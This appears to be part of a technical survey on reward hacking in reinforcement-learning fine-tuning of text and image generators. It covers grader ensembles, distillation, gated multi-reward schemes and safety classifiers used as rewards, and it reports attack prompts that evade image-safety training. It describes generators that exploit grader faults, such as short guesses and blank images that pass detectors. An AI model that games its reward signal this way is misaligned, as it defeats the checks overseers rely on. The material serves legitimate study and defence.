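A penalty towards the data is weaker against exploits that the data do not contain. A generator that uses such an exploit in a tenth of its images and otherwise matches the data has a divergence of only 0.11. In the usual direction, the divergence would be infinite. But a dataset stays fixed as the generator changes, and it doesn't preserve the pretrained model's mistakes. In DPOK's "Four roses" experiment, a penalty towards real pictures of roses would have helped the correction.

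## Graders that are harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from the reference model but doesn't fix the grader's faults. Other methods change the grader, or the way training uses its scores, so that exploiting a fault earns less reward.

### Ensembles

If several graders make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them should get a low score from the rest. Suppose five graders all give an ordinary answer a 2, while a bad answer gets a 9 from one grader and a 1 from the other four. Averaging the scores favours the bad answer, 2.6 to 2. Taking the median favours the ordinary answer, 2 to 1, and so does subtracting the standard deviation from the average, 2 to −0.6. But no rule for combining the scores helps if all five graders give the bad answer a 9.

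In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much graders' mistakes differ. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 graders for each task at each size were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

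The graders agreed much less about which answers were best. When two graders from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Graders from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers. The graders disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Ensembles of five graders led to better outputs than single graders, and ensembles whose graders had different pretraining did better than ensembles whose graders differed only in fine-tuning. Using the lowest of the five scores worked less well than the other three ways of combining the scores. Hacking continued wherever all five graders made the same mistake. For example, summaries became too short when the graders measured factual accuracy and too long when they measured overall quality, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers.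 Training graders with different random seeds cannot correct a bias in the human choices that they all learn from.

Ensembles also need scores on a common scale. A grader trained on comparisons has to get only the difference between two answers' scores right, so one grader may score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another. The median or minimum across graders then means little. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

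Much of the newer work reduces the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews graders that share one network and differ only in the output layer, graders that differ in small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters), and averages of several graders' weights. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted hacking better than ensembles of output layers. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging covers only graders with the same pretraining. In their tests, ensembles of such graders were less effective than ensembles of graders with different pretraining.

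An ensemble needs only scores, so it can include black-box graders. But a customer who pays for access to a grader cannot retrain it with other seeds to build the ensemble, and has to find other graders of the same quality. The obvious choices for images, HPSv2 and PickScore, are likely to share errors because both use a CLIP backbone.

### Reward-model distillation

DPO learns from human choices without a separate grader. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail when each answer appears in only one comparison. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. Beta can slow this growth but doesn't change its limit. The loss can approach its minimum even as the preferred answers become very rare, as long as the rejected ones become rare faster. In that case,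 the generator mostly writes answers that are not in the data.

They instead train a grader on the human choices, then fit the generator to its scores with the same squared error as PRDP and REBEL. This gives the log-ratio gap a finite target. Training uses a fixed collection of answers, so the grader can score them all once, before training starts. The cost of using a paid black-box grader is therefore known in advance.

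Distillation also copies the grader's faults. To reduce this risk, Fisch and colleagues use a family of plausible graders and maximise the generator's improvement according to whichever grader rates that improvement lowest. They prove that this amounts to adding another KL term to the loss.

This worst case differs from taking the lowest score for each answer. Suppose two graders give answer X scores of 4 and 0, answer Y scores of 0 and 4, and answer Z scores of 1 and 1. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 1, so using the lowest score favours Z. But a generator that writes X half the time and Y half the time averages 2 under either grader, while one that always writes Z averages 1. The worst case over whole generators is therefore less pessimistic, and it can favour varied answers when the graders disagree.

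In language experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the human choices were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the choices were biased. The method relies on the family of graders containing at least one reasonable grader. If every grader overrates long answers, the worst-case score overrates them too.

### Several graders for different qualities

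Trainers can also combine graders that measure different things, so that a generator loses reward if it sacrifices one quality for another. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tested this with a critic, a network that predicts the final score from a noisy intermediate image. The critic starts as a copy of the generator, with small added layers that output a separate score for each grader. Training uses these predictions to credit each denoising step separately, so a step that raises the predicted score becomes more probable.

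They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations without classifier-free guidance. Each score in the "one grader" rows comes from a separate run that used only that column's grader.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.228 |
| GRPO, one grader | 0.962 | 0.360 | 0.301 |
| Critic, one grader | 0.976 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| GRPO, all three graders | 0.771 | 0.339 | 0.280 |
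| Critic, all three graders | 0.924 | 0.313 | 0.277 |

Training on all three graders slowed progress on each. Every column in the table is a reward, so the evidence that this reduced hacking comes from sample images instead. Training on GenEval alone soon led to simplified scenes with missing backgrounds, and adding HPSv2.1 restored richer scenes while keeping the requested objects. Combining graders delayed hacking but did not prevent it, so Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early.

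Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without a KL penalty at about the same reward, saw similar hacking in both, and concluded that the penalty mainly slows training. In Flow-GRPO, however, runs with and without the penalty both reached a GenEval score of 0.95, and image quality was much higher with the penalty. Flow-GRPO's comparison is better measured, because Liang and colleagues describe the similarity only in words and give no held-out scores.

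#### When the combination causes the hacking

Adding rewards together can do harm even when each one is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When the two rewards had equal weight, the models stopped solving the problems and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens.

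This happens because brevity is easier to achieve than correctness. Suppose a careful solution is correct 60% of the time but always too long, while a guess is always short and never correct. If each reward is worth 0.5, the careful solution averages 0.3 and the guess 0.5. In a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update always leads to the easier behaviour if the rule treats both rewards equally and gives credit for either one alone.

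Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 should favor the careful solution, which earns 0.54, over the guess, which earns 0.1. But the small brevity weight has no effect on a hard problem where every answer in the group is wrong, because GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Short answers in that group score 0.1 and long ones score 0, and after the division a short answer gets the same advantage as if brevity were worth 1.

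Li and colleagues also tried a faulty second reward that gave credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. The models are versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion or 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Brevity, 4B: pass@4 | Brevity, 4B: tokens | Negative answers, 4B: pass@4 | Negative answers, 1.7B: pass@4 |
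|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

The smaller weight prevented the collapse in only one of these three settings. A version of PG-OT that Li and colleagues adapted from image generators also collapsed to nine-token guesses. Equal weights failed even without the division by the standard deviation, as expected from the guessing example. A run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and no division would test the explanation for that failure more directly, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

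Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the second reward only when the main one, the anchor, is also earned:

$$R=R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{second}}}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. Under this reward, solutions became 44% shorter at 4 billion parameters and 33% shorter at 1.7 billion, while pass@4 fell by three to five percentage points.

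To choose the anchor, TAG trains a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness every time. In mathematics, the other rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small move does not guarantee a trustworthy reward. An accurate grader can also require a large move if the original model makes many mistakes.

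They did not test image generators. A similar rule for images might reward PickScore only if the image passes GenEval. An attractive image of the wrong objects would then earn no reward, but an image that passed GenEval through a detector error would still earn one.

### Discounting uncertain scores

A trainer can also give less weight to doubtful scores. One simple way is to subtract the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores from the reward. GARDO strengthens the KL penalty when graders disagree, instead of reducing the reward.

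*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two signs of uncertainty: disagreement among several networks that each estimate an action's long-run reward, and disagreement among annotators about the reward itself. The more either group disagrees, the less the reward counts. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents than under standard methods, and almost no safety violations even with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations.

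The tests used small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with simulated annotators in place of people, so they provide little evidence about generators of images or text. The method also assumes that the reward's error is small wherever uncertainty is low. But if the reward consistently overrates an action, networks trained on it can all learn the same wrong value. Annotators who share a bias will also agree with each other. The discount misses these shared errors, as ensembles do.

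### Comparisons in place of scores

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tiny score differences that may be noise can produce full-sized advantages. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) therefore replaces scores with comparisons. A judge compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is its win rate. The paper argues that picking the better of two similar images is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score.

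Win rates alone do not prevent normalization from amplifying tiny differences between images. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however small the differences between them. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. When images are nearly equal, any improvement must therefore come from more accurate comparisons. Ranking images by a black-box grader's existing scores adds no information.

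Win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose one image scores 9.0 by exploiting the grader, while the others score 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 5.2 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5.1 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 5.0 | −0.64 | −1.34 |

With win rates, the best ordinary image now gets a positive advantage, but the exploiting image still gets the largest. A judge that consistently prefers over-saturated images, as HPSv2 does according to *Pref-GRPO*, can still be exploited. Comparing images in pairs also takes more compute, since a group of 24 images has 276 pairs.

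Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, keep the scores but make small differences count for less. They drop the division by each prompt's standard deviation and raise the size of the advantage to a power:

$$A=\operatorname{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

Here Δr is the image's score minus the group average. With γ = 1, an image ten times as far above the average gets a hundred times the advantage. The method then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch to keep training stable. On FLUX, it reached a GenEval score of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO. On the smaller Stable Diffusion v1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51.

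Using the size of score differences, which win rates ignore, assumes that large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. This is reasonable when the main problem is random noise, but dangerous when exploits earn unusually high scores, because images that use them then get an even larger share of the update.

### Retraining the grader

A grader usually learns from a fixed set of outputs, but fine-tuning changes what the generator produces. Retraining the grader on human judgments of the new outputs could correct mistakes that did not show up in the original data.

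The earlier example of three kinds of image shows why it matters when people judge the images. If the original model makes an image that exploits the grader once in a million times, a sample of 100,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including one. After training with a beta of 0.2, about 45 of the first 100 images people see would exploit the grader. A grader retrained on their judgments could then score such images lower. But the generator might find another fault, and each round of retraining needs new human judgments.

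Some methods update labels during training without adding new human information. Fisch and colleagues mention iterative data smoothing, in which a trained model replaces definite winners with soft labels, such as a 70% chance that one answer is better. This can reduce overfitting, but faults the model has already learned can persist in its labels.

Customers of a black-box grader usually cannot retrain it, but they can collect human judgments of the generator's new outputs and train a second grader on those judgments to use alongside the first.

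### Smoothing the grader

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. If a score depends on such details, a small change should make it fall sharply. Their method, RSA-FT, therefore replaces an image's score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\;\approx\;r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

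The approximation takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest, so it needs the grader's gradient. For example, an image that scores 9 but falls to 5 nearby counts as a 5, and one that scores 7 but falls only to 6.8 nearby as a 6.8.

RSA-FT also applies this idea to the generator's weights. It moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the update at that point, and applies that update to the original weights. This favours generators whose scores do not depend on a precise setting of the weights.

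While fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2, Kim and Sim tracked how far its score fell nearby, which they call sharpness. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These measurements all come from one training run, so sharpness and hacking may have increased together over time.

They then added RSA-FT to four methods that backpropagate through the grader. The arrows show how adding it changed the results on HPSv2's test prompts. The ImageReward results for DRTune and ReFL come from the ablation, because the main table conflicts with it.

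| Method | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

With plain AlignProp, the reward rose while PickScore fell below the original model's, which is a sign of hacking. With RSA-FT, both rose. But RSA-FT also raised the reward in every row, so part of its benefit may come from better optimisation in general. Both held-out graders, like HPSv2, were trained on human preferences, so they may have missed the same faults. Seventeen people also compared the images, but Kim and Sim treat these comparisons only as supporting evidence.

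Smoothing cannot remove a fault that covers a wide region of inputs. If a grader overrates saturated colours, slightly changed copies of a saturated image are still saturated and still score too high.

#### What could carry over to a black box

For future work, Kim and Sim suggest averaging scores over random noise and combining the method with PPO. Averaging needs no gradient, because the trainer only adds noise to several copies of each image, sends them to the grader and averages the scores. An image that passes a pass-or-fail test only because of a fragile detector error might then earn 0.25 instead of 1. With eight copies per image, a group of 24 images would need 192 grader calls.

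Random noise, however, is a much weaker test than a step along the gradient. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and the square root of that number is about 887. A random change therefore typically moves the image only about 1/887 as far along the gradient as a step of the same length in that direction. Much stronger noise would have a larger effect, but it could also damage features that the grader is supposed to measure.

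The change to the weights may transfer more easily, because a policy gradient estimates how the weights affect the average score without the grader's gradient. The trainer could proceed as follows:

1. Generate and score a group of images, and compute the policy gradient.
2. Move the weights a short distance against it, which should lower the average score.
3. Generate and score another group with those weights, and compute a new policy gradient.
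4. Restore the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

This doubles the number of images to generate and score, and noise in the first estimate could move the weights in a nearly random direction. Kim and Sim did not test such a version. In their ablation with AlignProp, though, changing only the weights raised ImageReward from 0.032 to 0.511, while changing only the images raised it to 0.453.

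Liang and colleagues train a differentiable critic that needs only scores from the grader, and they use its gradient to steer image generation after training. A trainer could smooth the critic's predictions as RSA-FT smooths a grader. This would guard against sharp errors in the critic, but the critic would still learn any broad bias in the black-box grader's scores.

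## Safety classifiers as graders of image generators

Developers also fine-tune image generators to stop them from making nudity, violence or other forbidden content. The grader is then often a safety classifier, which passes some violations and rejects some acceptable images. The exponential tilt determines how far training can exploit the missed violations, although none of the safety studies discussed below derives this.

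### A pass-or-fail grader

Suppose the grader gives 1 to every image that passes and 0 to every image that fails. The tilt multiplies the probability of each passing image by exp(1/beta), leaves the failing images as they were, and rescales the total. Let S be the original share of safe images, M the share of violations that the grader misses and C the share that it catches. If every safe image passes, the share of missed violations after training is

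$$\frac{M\,e^{1/\beta}}{(S+M)\,e^{1/\beta}+C}$$

As beta approaches zero, the caught violations disappear and this share approaches M/(S + M). The result depends heavily on the prompt.

| Prompt | | Safe | Caught violations | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| | Strong optimisation | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Invites violations | Before training | 1% | 95% | 4% |
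| | Strong optimisation | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A missed violation gets the same reward as a safe image, so the tilt doesn't change the ratio between them. Missed violations become more common only because the caught ones disappear. Their share can grow by a factor of at most one divided by the original pass rate, which is 1.09 for the first prompt and 20 for the second.

A user who kept generating images with the original model until one passed the classifier would get the same mixture. Ideal training is therefore no safer than using the classifier as a filter, but it avoids the discarded attempts, which would average 19 per accepted image for the second prompt. The bound also holds with a moving reference, because repeated tilts still multiply the probability of every passing image by the same factor.

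### Graded scores

Most classifiers return a probability. If a trainer uses it directly as the reward, the bound no longer holds. Suppose a missed violation scores 0.99 and a safe image scores 0.90. With a beta of 0.01, training raises the violation's probability relative to the safe image's by a factor of exp(0.09/0.01), or about 8,100. With these scores, missed violations make up 5% of images for the mostly harmless prompt at a beta of 0.1, 67% at 0.02 and more than 99% at 0.01.

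If the scores were reversed, the same factor would almost eliminate the missed violations. A graded score therefore helps when the classifier is more confident about safe images than about the violations it misses. But small differences near the top of the scale may have little to do with safety.

Turning the score into a pass or a fail restores the bound, but if every image in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. Capping the score, for example by counting everything above 0.90 as 0.90, gives confident passes the same reward and still distinguishes bad images from slightly better ones.

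### Why training can miss the ideal solution

The tilt adjusts the probability of each image separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on many prompts may teach the generator to draw people clothed in general, which could bring violations on the second prompt well below 80%. The rate could also end up higher than 80%, because a group of 24 images for that prompt has a 62% chance of including at least one missed violation but only a 21% chance of including at least one safe image, so early updates will mostly reinforce violations.

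The bound also depends on the KL penalty. Without one, all generators whose images always pass the classifier get the same reward, whether those images are all safe or all violations that the classifier misses. In a simplified generator with one adjustable weight per image, an ordinary policy gradient raises the weights of common passing images faster than those of rare ones, so the more common kind tends to make up most of the output.

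Wrongly rejecting safe images causes a different problem, because the generator can stop making them. Suppose that, for the first prompt, 15 of the 90 percentage points of safe images are beach photographs and the classifier rejects them all. Strong optimisation then stops the generator from making beach photographs but hardly changes the safety figures, with missed violations ending at 2.6% instead of 2.2%. A second safety detector cannot reveal this loss, because none of the remaining images became less safe. Detecting it requires measuring what the generator can still draw.

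### Early experiments with detectors and classifiers

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) tried using an object detector to remove people from generated images. Their method, DRaFT, backpropagates through a differentiable grader. For the prompt "a farmer market", they gave the detector the search terms "a person" and "people" and trained the generator to lower the detection scores. Most images had people in the background before training, but afterwards the images contained only vegetables. The paper shows example images but doesn't report counts or results from a second detector, so people the first detector overlooked could have gone unnoticed.

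Another of their experiments shows how a generator can get the label it is rewarded for without changing what the picture depicts. They prompted for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded images that an image classifier labelled as a cat. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. If a safety classifier relied on texture in the same way, a generator could learn to draw a forbidden scene with textures that the classifier accepts.

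DRaFT trains only small LoRA additions to the generator's weights. Multiplying these additions by a number below 1 moves the generator part of the way back to the original. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, held out PickScore, and found that this scaling limited overfitting to the grader better than a KL penalty or early stopping. However, they computed the penalty only at the last denoising step, so the result is weaker evidence against KL penalties in general. In safety training, scaling down the additions would probably also weaken the removal of unsafe content.

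### Three ways to build a safety reward

Three studies from 2026 use clipped policy gradients to train generators for safety. They differ in what supplies the score and in how much of the generator they update.

#### A classifier and a target caption

Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a classifier that gives each image a "neutral" and a "porn" score. Their safety reward is

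$$r_{\text{safe}}=p_{\text{neutral}}-2\,p_{\text{porn}}$$

An image with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 receives a reward of 0.7, and one with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 receives −1.4. This reward alone would allow any picture that the classifier labels neutral, so the method adds an alignment reward with two parts. For the first, a captioning model describes the image, a word filter deletes sexual terms from the description (changing "a nude woman with blond hair" to "a woman with blond hair", for example), and CLIP measures how well the image matches the filtered description. The second part is the image's CLIP score for the fixed caption "a photo of person wearing cloth".

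Han and Li rescale the safety and alignment rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and add them with equal weight. Neither part of the alignment reward uses the user's prompt. Training used only four prompts, "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic", and took 12 GPU-hours.

Stable Diffusion represents every prompt as 77 text positions, most of which are padding when the prompt is short. ForceForget also adds a separate trainable layer, the safe adapter, to process the last four positions, and uses LoRA weights to adjust how the rest are processed. Han and Li report that DDPO training removed nudity much more slowly without the adapter.

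#### A steered prompt

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, use no safety classifier in training. Their grader is HPSv2, which scores an image by how closely its vector matches that of the prompt. For an explicit prompt, this would reward explicit images, so they change the prompt's vector before scoring:

1. Average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction v.
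2. Treat a prompt as unsafe if its vector z points away from v, meaning that their dot product is negative.
3. For an unsafe prompt, replace z with z + 0.5v, rescaled to length 1. Leave other prompts unchanged.
4. Use the dot product of the resulting vector and the image's vector as the reward.

In two dimensions, let v be (1, 0) and the prompt be (−0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate measures safety and the second measures the subject. Without steering, an explicit image that matches the prompt exactly scores 1.0, and a safer image of the same subject at (0, 1) scores 0.8. Steering turns the prompt into about (−0.12, 0.99), which changes the scores to 0.87 for the explicit image and 0.99 for the safer one. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to answer explicit requests with safer pictures of the same subject.

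Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 GenEval-style prompts. Their KL penalty measures divergence from the generator of the previous iteration. They report that this divergence stayed below 0.05 and conclude that the model did not drift. However, small changes at each iteration can add up, so a low divergence between iterations cannot show that the model stayed close to the original.

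#### A controller for a frozen generator

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) leave the generator's weights unchanged and train a separate controller with about 0.8 million parameters. The controller sets how strongly to suppress unsafe content, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every fifth step of the 50-step denoising process.

To find what to suppress, the generator makes one noise prediction without a prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with an unsafe prompt. The controller subtracts only from components of the prediction that both prompts change in the same direction. For instance, if the user's prompt changes a component by 0.4 and the unsafe prompt changes it by 0.3, the controller can subtract a multiple of 0.3. If the two changes have opposite signs, it subtracts nothing.

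The unsafe score combines NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, with OpenAI's moderation service, at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The service is a true black box. To avoid calling it at every step, Han and Lee trained a small network to predict the combined score from the unfinished image. The reward for each intervention is

$$w_t\,(s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{after}})-0.001\,a^2-0.05\,\lVert z-z_{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

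Here s is the predicted unsafe score, w_t is a weight that rises from 0.1 to 1 during denoising, and a is the number the controller chooses. The last term measures how far the intervention moved the unfinished image. The finished image receives a further reward equal to its LAION aesthetic score minus its unsafe score plus half its CLIP score. Training used 1,400 unsafe prompts in seven categories, including hate and illegal activity, and 1,400 ordinary image captions.

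Han and Lee say the penalty for intervening helps preserve image quality, but under their published settings it never exceeds 0.001. The distance term and the final reward probably matter more. Removing the final reward barely changed safety but clearly worsened image quality. The controller also has few ways to exploit its graders, because it can only adjust how strongly it suppresses one direction.

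### Safety under detectors not used in training

All three studies report results from at least one detector that did not supply the reward. ForceForget and SafeDiffusion-R1 use NudeNet for this. In Han and Lee's controller, NudeNet is part of the reward, so the independent check is Q16, a CLIP-based classifier of inappropriate images. The unsafe test prompts in the table all come from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, though Han and Lee rewrote some of them with attack methods.

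| Training | Held-out measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Li, ForceForget | NudeNet: body parts detected | 810 | 38 |
| Kumar and colleagues, main version | NudeNet: body parts detected | 646 | 31 |
| Same, unsafe phrases only | NudeNet: body parts detected | 646 | 15 |
| Kumar and colleagues, main version | Q16: inappropriate images | 48.9% | 18.1% |
| Same, unsafe phrases only | Q16: inappropriate images | 48.9% | 33.4% |
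| Han and Lee, ordinary unsafe prompts | Q16: inappropriate images | 43% | 20% |
| Han and Lee, adversarial prompts | Q16: inappropriate images | 51% | 18% |

The first two studies started with different numbers of detections, 810 and 646, although both used Stable Diffusion v1.4, the same prompts and the same detection threshold. Their final counts are therefore not directly comparable. ForceForget and the main version of SafeDiffusion-R1 both removed about 95% of detections.

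These totals include feet, bellies and armpits. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks alone fell from 435 to 10 with ForceForget and from 304 to 4 with the main version of SafeDiffusion-R1. The variant with only unsafe phrases left 3, so almost all of the difference between its total of 15 and the main version's 31 comes from feet, bellies and armpits. The abstract of *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives the 15 detections alongside the 18.07% rate of inappropriate images, but no single version of the model achieved both.

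The main version trained on nudity, yet Q16 flagged a smaller share of images in all seven categories of inappropriate content, including violence (down from 46.3% to 17.3%) and self-harm (from 47.9% to 15.9%). Kumar and colleagues interpret this as generalisation, but their safe phrases also mention violence, gore and weapons, which may explain part of the drop. Q16 and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, so they may share some errors. NudeNet, which detects particular body parts, is a more independent check, but it covers only nudity.

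For ForceForget, Han and Li also used a fine-tuned Q16. After they trained a version of ForceForget against both nudity and violence, the classifier classified 13.2% of its images for sexual prompts and 12.1% of its images for violent prompts as inappropriate, down from 35.6% and 34.4%.

With Han and Lee's controller on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the reward's detectors flagged 21% of images for ordinary unsafe prompts and 17% for adversarial ones. Q16's rates are nearly the same, which suggests that the controller did not succeed mainly by exploiting its graders' errors, but about a fifth of the images were still inappropriate. Q16 flagged 23% and 22% of images with SAFREE, which needs no training. With 647 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, so the controller's advantage over SAFREE on ordinary unsafe prompts could be chance. Han and Lee's significance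 tests use the training score instead of Q16.

#### Prompts designed to evade the safeguards

Han and Li tested ForceForget on published prompts from three attack methods, Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D. NudeNet found no exposed intimate parts in 100%, 100% and 99.6% of the resulting images, respectively, compared with 0%, 0% and 36.8% of the original model's images. However, the attackers wrote these prompts before ForceForget existed, and a new attack aimed at the trained generator might succeed more often.

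Han and Lee tested stronger attacks in which they started with a safe prompt, then switched to an unsafe one partway through generation and altered the unfinished image to raise its final unsafe score. When they switched with 25 of the 50 steps left, 33% of the controller's images were unsafe, compared with 72% of the original model's. With 15 steps left, the controller had less time to correct the image, and 48% were unsafe. When the attacks also accounted for the controller's behaviour, Q16 classified 35% of images as inappropriate.

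### Images that pass because they show nothing

A generator can pass even a perfect nudity detector by making useless images. Kumar and colleagues compared several rewards on the nudity prompts, using NudeNet's average unsafe score. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so a lower score is better.

| Reward | Unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
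| Original model | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Match ordinary prompts, avoid unsafe ones | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| Same, with a penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Avoid unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steered prompt | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

When the reward was only the negative of the match with an unsafe prompt, the generator learned to make blurred, structureless pictures that matched no prompt. NudeNet, a safety detector independent of the reward, correctly gave them a very low unsafe score because they contained no nudity. The second detector therefore did not expose the failure, but the CLIP score and FID did.

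A pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty would not favour such pictures over ordinary safe ones, because both would pass. The negative match score favours them because it keeps rising as an image becomes less like the unsafe prompt. A steered prompt counters this by describing an image to make as well as one to avoid. Steering is only a partial safeguard, because SafeDiffusion-R1 with a larger set of safe phrases scored only 10.8% on GenEval, compared with 42.1% for the original model.

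ForceForget combines a safety reward with an alignment reward that favors pictures of clothed people. Han and Li tested the two rewards separately, using NudeNet to measure the share of images without exposed intimate parts. After 50 rounds of training, the safety reward alone reached 96.1%, but the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 31.05 after ten rounds to 29.84. The alignment reward alone reached 93.9% with a CLIP score of 31.01. Han and Li conclude that the alignment reward struggles to remove nudity, but it came within about two percentage points of the safety reward, so rewarding pictures of clothed people evidently removes much of the nudity that the classifier is usually expected to remove.

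Combining the two rewards gave 98.0% after 60 rounds. Doubling the weight of the safety reward unexpectedly lowered the figure to 82.0%. Han and Li give one result for each setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the drop.

### The cost to ordinary images

FID on ordinary captions rose in all three studies. FID depends on the number of images and other details, so only changes within a study are informative.

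| Training | FID: original → trained | CLIP score: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Li, ForceForget | 19.59 → 26.73 | 31.33 → 30.53 |
| Kumar and colleagues, main version | 37.35 → 52.28 | 0.313 → 0.311 |
| Han and Lee, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 14.43 → 15.76 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

Han and Lee's controller, which leaves the generator unchanged, had the smallest effect on FID but the largest relative drop in CLIP score. ForceForget sometimes turned harmless requests into low-quality images, and Han and Li note that earlier reinforcement learning had also pushed generators towards cartoons and illustrations. ForceForget could still draw recognisable people. A face-recognition program identified the requested celebrity in 90.7% of test images, the second-best result among the methods compared.

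Kumar and colleagues attribute their higher FID mainly to training on generated images instead of real ones, and argue that it reflects a shift in distribution more than a loss of quality. Their sample images partly support this, but a shift on ordinary prompts is still a side effect of safety training.

They also emphasise that GenEval rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. But most of the training prompts were GenEval-style, and much of the gain came from prompts for two objects, while counting became slightly worse. A version trained only on nudity prompts, which is a better test of side effects, scored 44.1%. Safety training therefore does not necessarily harm a generator's ability to follow ordinary prompts, even when it changes the overall look of the images.

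### What regression might change

None of the three studies compares reward-difference regression with reinforcement learning on the same safety grader. With a pass-or-fail score, there is a specific reason to expect a difference. For a passing and a failing image, the regression's target for the gap between their log-ratios is 1/beta. For two passing images a and b, the target is zero, so the loss is

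$$\ell=(s_a-s_b)^2$$

The loss therefore grows if training raises the ratio of missed violations to safe images above its level in the reference model. A policy gradient without a KL penalty has no term that penalizes this shift, so chance can decide which kind of passing image becomes dominant. With an equal KL penalty, the two methods have the same ideal solution and could differ only in how closely they approach it.

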